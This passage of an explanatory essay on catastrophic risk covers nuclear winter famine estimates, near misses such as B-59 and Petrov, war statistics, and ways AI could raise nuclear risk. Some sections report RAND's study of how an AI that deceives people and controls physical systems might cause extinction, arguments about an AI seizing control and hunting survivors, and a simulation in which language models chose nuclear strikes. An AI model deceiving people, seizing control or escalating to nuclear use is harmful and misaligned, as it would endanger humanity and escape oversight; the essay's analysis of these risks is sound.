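The team therefore concludes that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. It used population figures for 2010, when the countries it studied had 6.7 billion people, so Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold is about a billion deaths. By the team's estimates, the war that produces 16 million tonnes of soot would kill slightly fewer people than that, and all the larger wars would kill more.

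India and Pakistan could not fight the largest of these regional wars today, because it would take 500 weapons and they have about 360 between them. The war in which famine kills 2.1 billion people would use about 70 per cent of those weapons, and each one used would need a yield of 100 kilotonnes.

### What the famine estimates assume

The estimates assume that international trade in food stops and that people eat all stored food in the first year. They also assume that each country then turns half of its animal feed into food for people and gives as many people as possible a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day, while the rest get no food.

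The team calculated that with 47 million tonnes of soot in the air, the world could still feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across borders. The 2.5 billion deaths in that case therefore depend on how people respond as well as on the climate. Equal sharing is very unlikely, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though the world grew more than enough food. But a partial recovery of trade could save many lives. Better management would help much less in the largest war, where eating everything that households now waste would reduce the number without food only from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion.

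The team also left out greenhouses, hardier crop varieties, new farmland in warmer regions, and foods such as seaweed and mushrooms. These would lower the toll, although the team doubts that farmers could make all the changes by the second year. It also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through. These would raise the toll.

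### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

An even larger uncertainty is how much soot burning cities would send into the atmosphere. The Rutgers team placed a chosen amount of soot in a model atmosphere and calculated what followed, without simulating the fires themselves.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires that a war with 100 bombs of 15 kilotonnes would cause. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier researchers had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it, and the simulation showed no nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes high in the atmosphere, their climate model produced much the same cooling as earlier work. The two sides therefore disagree mainly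 about how cities burn, and much less about what soot does in the stratosphere.

Three scientists who later worked on the famine estimates replied that Reisner's group had chosen a place with too little to burn. The group had based its fire on a suburb of Atlanta, and the cities of India and Pakistan are far denser. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, then varied the amount of fuel and found that it largely determines whether the smoke cools the world. Smoke from a fire with a lot of fuel rises high enough to do so, but when there is little fuel it stays low and rain washes it out.

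Some forecasters in a 2022 tournament noted that most research on nuclear winter seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control, according to the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. They added that frightening results may have led the researchers to campaign, rather than the reverse. One could equally suspect a weapons laboratory of preferring reassuring answers, but researchers' motives are not evidence of how much of a city such as Karachi would burn.

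The US Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not estimate the consequences of any particular war, so it did not settle the dispute. In an Arms Control Association article about the review, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes scientists as divided.

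According to the committee, uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and is greatest about the fires and their smoke and about how people would react. Researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests. The great urban fires of the past may be poor guides because building materials have changed. Collapsed buildings burn differently from standing ones, in ways that nobody understands well. Researchers also know little about how much soot rain would remove.

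The committee also criticised the war scenarios in earlier research. Many involved tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The largest scenario that the National Academies propose for future modelling has 2,000 warheads, some aimed outside cities, while the Rutgers team's largest has more than twice as many, all aimed at cities. At the study's launch, the Academies urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*.

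However, fewer warheads would not reduce the cooling in proportion, because once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, more smoke makes little difference. The figure of 5 billion deaths is best read as what could happen if many cities burned fiercely and countries stopped trading food. A large nuclear war could plausibly devastate civilisation, but nobody has shown that it would. The chance that a small regional war would do so depends heavily on how its cities burned.

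### Why extinction is a much higher bar

Even the worst of these famines would leave about a billion survivors out of the original 6.7 billion people, after subtracting the direct deaths and the 5.3 billion people without food. Australia would keep more of its food than most countries, because wheat provides almost half of its calories once trade stops, and its wheat holds up well in the models. New Zealand would also suffer less, though both countries would probably receive many refugees.

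RAND published a study in May 2025 on whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team was sceptical. It started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team examined whether an AI could exterminate people using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, but not whether one would want to.

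Vermeer's team concluded that even an AI able to launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely fail to cause human extinction. People are too numerous and scattered to target directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

RAND's findings on engineered pathogens were less reassuring. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought deliberately designed pathogens might kill almost everyone they reached. The main obstacle would be isolated communities, which an attacker would have to find and destroy separately. RAND could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction and did not rule it out, according to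 The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*.

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, was the clearest extinction threat the team found. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Someone would have to produce them on a vast scale without being stopped. In a passage of its report quoted by The Sociable, the team admits that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

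In all three scenarios, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintenance. RAND considers extinction implausible unless a person or system deliberately tries to cause it. It notes that an attacker could combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic. A small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

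The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI which had taken control of the world would have unlimited time to look for survivors. Isolated communities might survive a sudden attack, but they would have little protection from such a search. This is a good answer to the problem of scattered survivors, but it does not explain how the AI would take control, or how it would run its power stations and factories without people.

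RAND also examined only methods that people already understand. Its analysis can show that nuclear weapons are a poor way to kill everyone, but it provides little evidence about tools that nobody has invented. Because RAND considered only extinction, it left out the other kind of existential catastrophe, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

### What forecasters expect

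The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked 169 people to estimate such dangers. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, a slightly lower bar than Bostrom's. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the median estimates for the period to 2100, with "experts" meaning specialists in the risk concerned:

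| Danger | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% |

Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe. This is because both groups thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to end in extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough chance of that happening. For nuclear weapons, the chance is about one in 54 for superforecasters and one in 15 for experts. For AI, it is about one in six for superforecasters and one in four for experts.

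Disagreement about nuclear winter was a major reason the nuclear forecasts varied. Some participants thought a small exchange could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Those who thought extinction unlikely pointed out that a great-power war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people live on remote islands and in the Arctic.

These numbers are opinions, and there are reasons to treat them cautiously. Only 13 specialists answered the nuclear questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a companion survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor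 of about a million.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, though superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3 per cent and experts at 8.6 per cent. But people who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about the long term, so the results do not show whose estimates of extinction to trust.

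Later surveys have focused more on catastrophe than on extinction. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median answer was 5 per cent, according to a summary from the Harvard Kennedy School.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 was 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. With rapid progress, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total to AI. People who study AI for a living may overrate its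 importance, but their answers suggest that they do not see nuclear war as the worst catastrophe that could happen.

### Room for something worse

Even if greater destructive power no longer deters rivals any further, it can still increase how much humanity stands to lose. By Parfit's reasoning, a disaster that leaves no survivors is far worse than a war that leaves a billion, and the Cold War showed only how rivals act when they risk something close to such a war.

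Suppose rivals were as careful with a new technology as they have been with nuclear weapons, and a catastrophe from it were as likely to end in extinction as the forecasters thought an AI catastrophe would be. The risk of extinction from that technology would still be about four times the risk from nuclear weapons on the experts' figures, and ten times on the superforecasters'.

There were nearly six times as many nuclear warheads in 1986 as there are today, so the Cold War may have been a harder test than today's arsenals suggest. But the cooling caused by smoke levels off as more smoke accumulates, so six times the warheads would not have caused six times the cooling. Nobody has shown that even the 1986 arsenals could have killed everyone.

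The same evidence counts against the pessimistic view that a great-power nuclear war would end humanity, and it makes rivalry a less obvious route to extinction. Both of RAND's more plausible methods would require someone to keep killing long after winning any war, and governments that compete for territory or influence have no reason to do that. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual might do it, as might an AI system that had escaped its owners. Great-power rivalry could still make extinction more likely by helping such actors, for example if states developed pathogens that a cult later obtained, or built AI too hastily to control it.

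## What the record of war since 1945 can and cannot show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This record is consistent with deterrence keeping the danger as low as Waltz and Fearon expect, but a considerably more dangerous world could also have produced it.

If the chance of nuclear use is *p* in every year, regardless of what happened before, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

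| Yearly risk of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record all but rules out the worst fears of the 1940s. If the yearly risk of nuclear use had been 10 per cent, the world would have had about a one in 5,000 chance of reaching 2026 without it. The record is much less useful for distinguishing a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, because such a long period without nuclear use is only about twice as likely under the lower risk. Over the next hundred years, though, the higher risk would bring a 63 per cent chance of nuclear use and the lower one about 10 per cent.

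If the yearly risk were 3.6 per cent, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row would be only one in twenty, so statisticians would call 3.6 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. A common shortcut, 3 divided by the number of years, gives 3.7 per cent. This calculation requires no prior guess about the risk, but it gives only an upper bound.

A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can provide a single best estimate. After *n* years without an event, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. The rule assumes that every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent was initially equally likely, so someone using it in 1945 would have considered the risk as likely to be above 50 per cent as below it. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives 0.6 per cent for the same record.

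All these figures cover any use of a nuclear weapon in war, from a single torpedo to an all-out exchange, so the risk of a war that devastates civilisation must be lower. They also depend on the assumption that the risk is constant. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If a war would have turned nuclear, even his lower figure makes the risk from that one crisis about the same as the risk from 40 years at 1 per cent a year.

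### The submarine off Cuba

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were trying to force Soviet submarines near Cuba to the surface. Four submarines had sailed from the Soviet Arctic at the start of the month, each carrying one nuclear torpedo.

Vadim Orlov led a radio-interception team on one of them, B-59. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* describes nearly flat batteries, temperatures of 45 to 50°C and men fainting in the foul air. Depth charges exploded beside the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. He shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. He controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff.

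The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, places the critical moment later, after B-59 had surfaced that night. American planes flew low over the conning tower, dazzled the men on it with searchlights and fired cannon. Savitsky thought he was under attack. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

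Much of this second version comes from a 2012 interview with the commander of a different submarine. Arkhipov's 1997 talk, published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, confirms the searchlights and gunfire but omits the nuclear order and his own role. He says that a captain might have dived by instinct, and that nobody under water would then have asked whether the plane had fired at the submarine or past it. In a popular version, repeated by the magazine Nautilus, Arkhipov vetoed a launch that the other two senior officers wanted, but neither Orlov nor the Archive describes a veto.

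The witnesses therefore disagree about how the danger passed, but there is good evidence that an exhausted captain who thought he might be at war called for his nuclear torpedo. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that a separate branch of the military kept most Soviet warheads in storage, but that this safeguard did not cover submarines, whose crews took custody of their warheads before sailing. Soviet weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use. A launch would not necessarily have led to all-out war, though the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, thinks the US Navy would probably have replied with nuclear depth charges.

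### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. Relations were very tense. Weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had learned in training that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that he also had no confirmation from telescopes or radar. He wasn't certain, but he reported the warning as a false alarm.

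Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that anyone would have launched, though he praises the judgement of Petrov, who is often called the man who saved the world. Several levels of command stood between Petrov and the Soviet leaders. In peacetime the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until those leaders sent a preliminary command. Even then, the procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding whether to retaliate.

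The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough weapons to survive an attack for it to retaliate, which is how second-strike capability is meant to work. One document that Podvig cites assumes that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Chatham House notes that Petrov's report may have prevented a preliminary command, which would have brought the missiles a step closer to launch in an already dangerous month. The procedure may also have changed since. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, although Podvig suspects that its basic procedures remain the same.

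### Luck, safeguards and the histories nobody sees

People who trust deterrence can read both incidents as successes, since in each case someone checked the evidence and held back. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks this reading leaves out luck. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he writes that political and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck, while scholars have failed to account for it. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson credited the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis to "plain dumb luck". Waltz's critic Scott Sagan and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow also give luck a large role. An earlier article by Pelopidas, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous. Leaders who believe their predecessors were always in control may take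 greater risks in the next crisis.

Near misses can be compared by counting the barriers that remained between each incident and nuclear use. If each barrier fails one time in ten, independently of the others, an incident with four barriers left has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in nuclear use, and an incident with one left has a one in ten chance. On this test the safeguards reading fits 1983 fairly well, because Petrov was near the bottom of a long chain of command, but it fits B-59 badly. The captain was out of contact with his superiors and had the weapon on board, and what stopped him may have been a blocked stairway and one calm officer.

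Barriers can also fail together, because a crisis that frightens a duty officer also frightens his superiors. Historians may not know about every incident, either. Podvig is fairly confident that they know of the most serious Soviet incidents, but the story of B-59 remained secret until 1995.

The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has not gone extinct, whether the risk was high or low, so the absence of extinction is weak evidence that the risk was low.

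For nuclear war the problem is smaller, because some people would survive to observe it. In an extreme case, any nuclear use would leave only 15 per cent of people alive, roughly the share who survive in the worst famine estimates. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, only 44 per cent of possible histories would reach 2026 without nuclear use, but they would contain about 84 per cent of all the people alive in 2026. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, that share of people would be 99 per cent. Most people would see a record without nuclear use at either level of risk, so they could infer little from it about which risk they had lived with.

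Philosophers dispute whether people should reason as though they were a random pick from everyone in every possible history. If they shouldn't, the original calculation stands. Most nuclear uses would also kill far fewer people than this, and in those cases survivorship makes little difference. Survivorship is a reason to take less comfort from the record, but a much weaker one than the small number of years it covers.

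### How long a peace has to last

Wars between states provide more data than nuclear war, which has not occurred since 1945. Historians call the period since the Second World War the "long peace" because large wars have been rarer and the strongest states have mostly avoided fighting each other directly. The question is whether something changed after 1945 or the world has just had a quiet spell.

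The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether chance could explain the absence of very large wars since 1945, using a model that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson developed in the 1940s. In the model, the yearly chance of a new war is constant and war sizes follow a power law, meaning that most wars are small and a few are enormous. The median war since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million. For any threshold above about 7,000 battle deaths, wars that reach ten times that threshold are only about 3.4 times rarer than wars that reach it. With sizes this uneven, long periods without a very large war happen by chance.

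*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates results that Clauset first published in 2018. Large wars, defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about once every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, but only once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated many histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62 per cent contained a period at least as peaceful as the long peace. The long peace would have to continue for about another hundred years after 2003 to count as a statistically significant change. Under the model's assumptions, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

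The risk may still have fallen despite these results. With only 95 wars, few of them large, the test could easily miss a real improvement. Clauset says that the data can rule out only a dramatic change. He also notes that Europe may have become more peaceful while other regions became less so.

Other researchers do find a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports some evidence of a decline from 1947, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) gives 1950 as the best estimate of when battle deaths changed. *Pi-Change* (2026) also supports the long peace, although its method assumed in advance that changes were likely around 1914 and 1939. But *Forecasting* (2020) endorses Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb's view that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller found no long-run decline in how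 deadly wars are. He also found that the clearest fall in how often states fight came at the end of the Cold War, not in 1945.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Clauset counts absolute deaths. Dividing deaths by world population nearly always produces a decline, because the population has grown so much. This makes sense for measuring an individual's risk of dying in battle, but it is less clear that a war's size should grow in proportion to world population.

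Conflicts between states have become more common in recent years. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, up from two in 2023. One was between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. *Conflict Trends*, a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, adds that the trend continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran. Most of these conflicts were small, and Uppsala counts any that cause at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The war in Ukraine is large by Clauset's definition, but one such war in two decades would not by itself break the pattern of the long peace.

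Small conflicts still matter because they can grow. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied how death tolls changed from year to year within wars. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, whereas wars between states carried a continuing risk of escalation. This contrast is tentative because the data included only 18 conflicts between states that lasted more than a year.

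None of this isolates the effect of nuclear weapons. Most of the wars involved states without them, and the long peace also coincided with new alliances, more trade and the spread of democracy. The statistics cannot show which of these, if any, kept the great powers from fighting. They are also a poor guide to wars far larger than any so far. Nautilus reported Clauset's calculation that the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, which implies roughly a 5 per cent chance per century. But such a war would cause 60 times as many battle deaths as the Second World War, and nobody knows whether the pattern extends that far.

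### Whether deadlier tools have meant more death

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), points to a graph of deaths in war per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend. The pessimistic argument implies that it should have risen as armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok adds that computing became about ten million times cheaper without cyberattacks overwhelming the internet, and that the cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

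Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers need secure computers of their own, so a tool that helps attackers also causes trouble for them. He concludes that people who expect AI to be different need strong evidence.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that death rates do not measure the offense-defense balance. The balance differs from one pair of opponents to another. Easy conquest can also mean few deaths, because the war ends quickly, while strong defences can lead to years of mass killing, as in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Four states now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, far more than the four strongest groups could have held in prehistoric times.

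A stable average also does not protect the losers of a particular war. Stronger societies have destroyed many weaker ones during a temporary advantage. O'Keefe is mainly concerned with an AI system that turned against humanity, which might need only one such advantage to succeed. It might also escape Tabarrok's constraint, because it could poison the air without needing to breathe it.

O'Keefe also objects that averages hide the extremes. On his reading of the graph, no war before 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but wars that deadly have happened several times a century since. A commenter suggested that the world wars stand out partly because so many countries fought at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population, by the commenter's figure, but barely affected the world total because it was confined to one country. If the commenter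 is right, the graph reflects wider wars as well as deadlier weapons, though the risk of many connected countries fighting at once is still a cause for concern.

Clauset's results also cast doubt on the average, because when a few huge wars account for most deaths, the average depends on whether one of them fell within the period. The danger of an extremely deadly war could therefore be growing even though six centuries of data show no trend. The graph also records only what states did with their weapons, so nuclear arsenals, which nobody has used since 1945, barely appear in it. Tabarrok's evidence counts against the claim that more destructive power always brings more death, but it cannot show how many people would die if restraint failed.

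### When attacking becomes easier

Analysts have usually assumed that as attacking becomes easier, war becomes more likely and the world becomes worse off. Fearon argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) that the historical record on military technology suggests the opposite. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) challenges the assumption that the world becomes worse off, using a model of two equal states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack.

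When defence is much easier than attack, both states are safe with few weapons. As attack becomes easier, each must spend more to deter the other, and at some point peace breaks down. If neither attack nor defence has much of an advantage, extra weapons make the most difference to who wins, so both sides commit a large share of their resources and the war is long and destructive. If attack is much easier still, war is likely but short, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. An intermediate advantage for the attacker is therefore the worst case.

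Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until new weapons and better organisation allowed three successive leaders to unite the country, and a long peace followed. They urge caution in applying the result, because governments have often overestimated how easy an attack would be. Austria-Hungary in 1914, Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 all expected quick victories, but their wars lasted years. The model also measures the welfare of states by their resources, so it is little help in judging a victory that brings tyranny. Bressler and colleagues think it would be better to unite states by agreement than by conquest.

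Nuclear weapons can change the result by making even certain victory too costly. In the simplest version of the model, attacking never pays if

*c* > *v*/2 + *d*(*g* + *a*).

Here *c* is the yearly cost of the war to the winner, which the model treats as permanent, and *v* is the value of what the two states dispute. *g* is the value of ruling the loser's territory, *a* is yearly arms spending, and *d* is the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one. The right-hand side is the victor's gain, which consists of the half of the disputed goods it did not already have and, from the following year, the loser's territory and an end to arms spending. With illustrative values of 0.2 for *v*, 0.5 for *g* and 0.1 for *a*, all as shares of a state's yearly resources, and 0.9 for *d*, the gain is 0.64. At these values, a war that cost the winner more than 64 per cent of its resources every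 year would never be worth starting, however easy it was to win.

Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition. They note that nuclear weapons can create it only if both sides have second-strike capability and a credible threat to use it. A sensor that found every hidden missile would therefore lower *c* by preventing retaliation.

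## Whether AI makes war between nuclear powers more likely

AI could make war between nuclear powers more likely by making leaders more frightened, hurried or confident than they should be, even if it never found a hidden missile. Writers describe five main routes to war: fear of a disarming first strike, automated forces that escalate too fast, misjudgement of a rival's strength, attacks meant to stop a rival's AI programme, and a fight over Taiwan. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear risk. Most of the evidence therefore consists of proposed mechanisms, historical parallels and simulations.

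### Fear of a disarming first strike

A government that expects to lose its nuclear forces in a surprise attack has a reason to use them first in a crisis, and AI might create that expectation. Horowitz describes drones that constantly watch mobile missile launchers while software combines their images with other intelligence in near-real time. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing missile submarines.

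He also explains why this may not be enough. Knowing a launcher's position is useful only until the launcher moves. For illustration, if a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres. Small underwater drones have little power and cannot easily transmit while submerged, so they would struggle to follow a submarine and report its position.

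Faster research might remove some of these obstacles. In OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that a decade brings a century's worth of advances. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them began its first patrol, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of the level once expected by the time that submarine retired. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and AI could also speed up research on hiding submarines, as Geist's argument suggests, but a navy cannot replace its submarines as quickly as a rival can install new sensors.

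Leaders may also act on a threat that does not exist. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, whether or not it is true.

A government that doubts its deterrent need not attack out of fear, though. It can build more missiles, hide them better or prepare to launch at the first warning, and any of these is less reckless than attacking a nuclear power whose own forces still work. But being ready to launch on warning makes accidents more likely. Horowitz expects governments with little confidence in their second-strike forces to take the greatest risks with AI.

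The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a precedent for partly automated nuclear retaliation. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to retaliate. Researchers disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. It may even have reduced the pressure to launch early, because leaders who trusted it could wait until they were sure of an attack. Unless both sides already think war is certain, fear of a first strike seems more likely to cause war through hasty procedures and false alarms than through a deliberate decision to attack.

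### Forces that escalate faster than leaders can act

In May 2010 American share prices collapsed within minutes and largely recovered the same day. Automated trading programs contributed to the collapse by reacting to one another. Brundage fears a military equivalent, which he calls a flash war. One side's automated system responds to an apparent threat, the other side's system responds to that, and the exchange does great damage before anyone understands what is happening. This could happen even with people formally in charge, if they approved whatever the software recommended. Hotlines might be too slow to help, and in 2025 Brundage saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare.

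A flash war would require both sides to have given machines wide freedom to fire. Horowitz doubts they would do this with their most important weapons, because leaders want to control escalation and armed forces want systems that work. The United States, for example, decided not to fly its new B-21 bomber on nuclear missions without a crew.

Recent fighting offers some support for his view. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how all sides used AI in the war between the United States and Iran, in which American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. People still made the decision to go to war, and they kept control of the fighting. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the war was not between two advanced automated forces of similar strength.

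Even without a flash war, faster conventional fighting could make nuclear weapons less safe. Leaders who think they could lose within hours may authorise commanders to launch without asking, or plan to fire as soon as sensors report an attack. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, also warns about the entanglement of conventional and nuclear systems. If one command network serves both kinds of force, an attack on it meant to disrupt conventional forces might look like the start of a nuclear strike.

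AI Frontiers expects new missiles to shorten decision time as well. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a reported strike and decide how to respond. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten. Losing this time matters most to a government that thinks it has to launch before the missiles land. A government with secure second-strike forces can wait for proof, as Soviet procedure required in 1983. AI might even give leaders more time by recognising launches sooner.

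However, operators may trust such software too much. Developers have no real nuclear missile attacks to train it on, so they must use simulated ones. Real attacks are also so rare that nearly every alarm will be false. If the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent a year and the system raises one false alarm a year, about 999 alarms in every 1,000 are false. Someone in Petrov's position should therefore be very suspicious of any alarm, but experiments suggest that people find this hard. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They overlooked events the aid had missed and followed its advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

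Horowitz thinks this danger is greatest when a technology is new and people overrate it. After some failures they may trust it too little, and ignore a system that correctly identifies an alarm as false. Their trust comes to match its performance only with experience. If he is right, the riskiest time to put AI into early-warning systems is the next few years, when rivalry gives governments the most reason to hurry.

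### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, describes 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and informed only the model whose action had been changed.

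Each model played a side 14 times, with a game against itself counting as two. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are intended for military targets in the area of the fighting, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
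|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Overall, the models used nuclear weapons in about three-quarters of cases. AI Frontiers reports 95 per cent, but in Payne's results that is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum.

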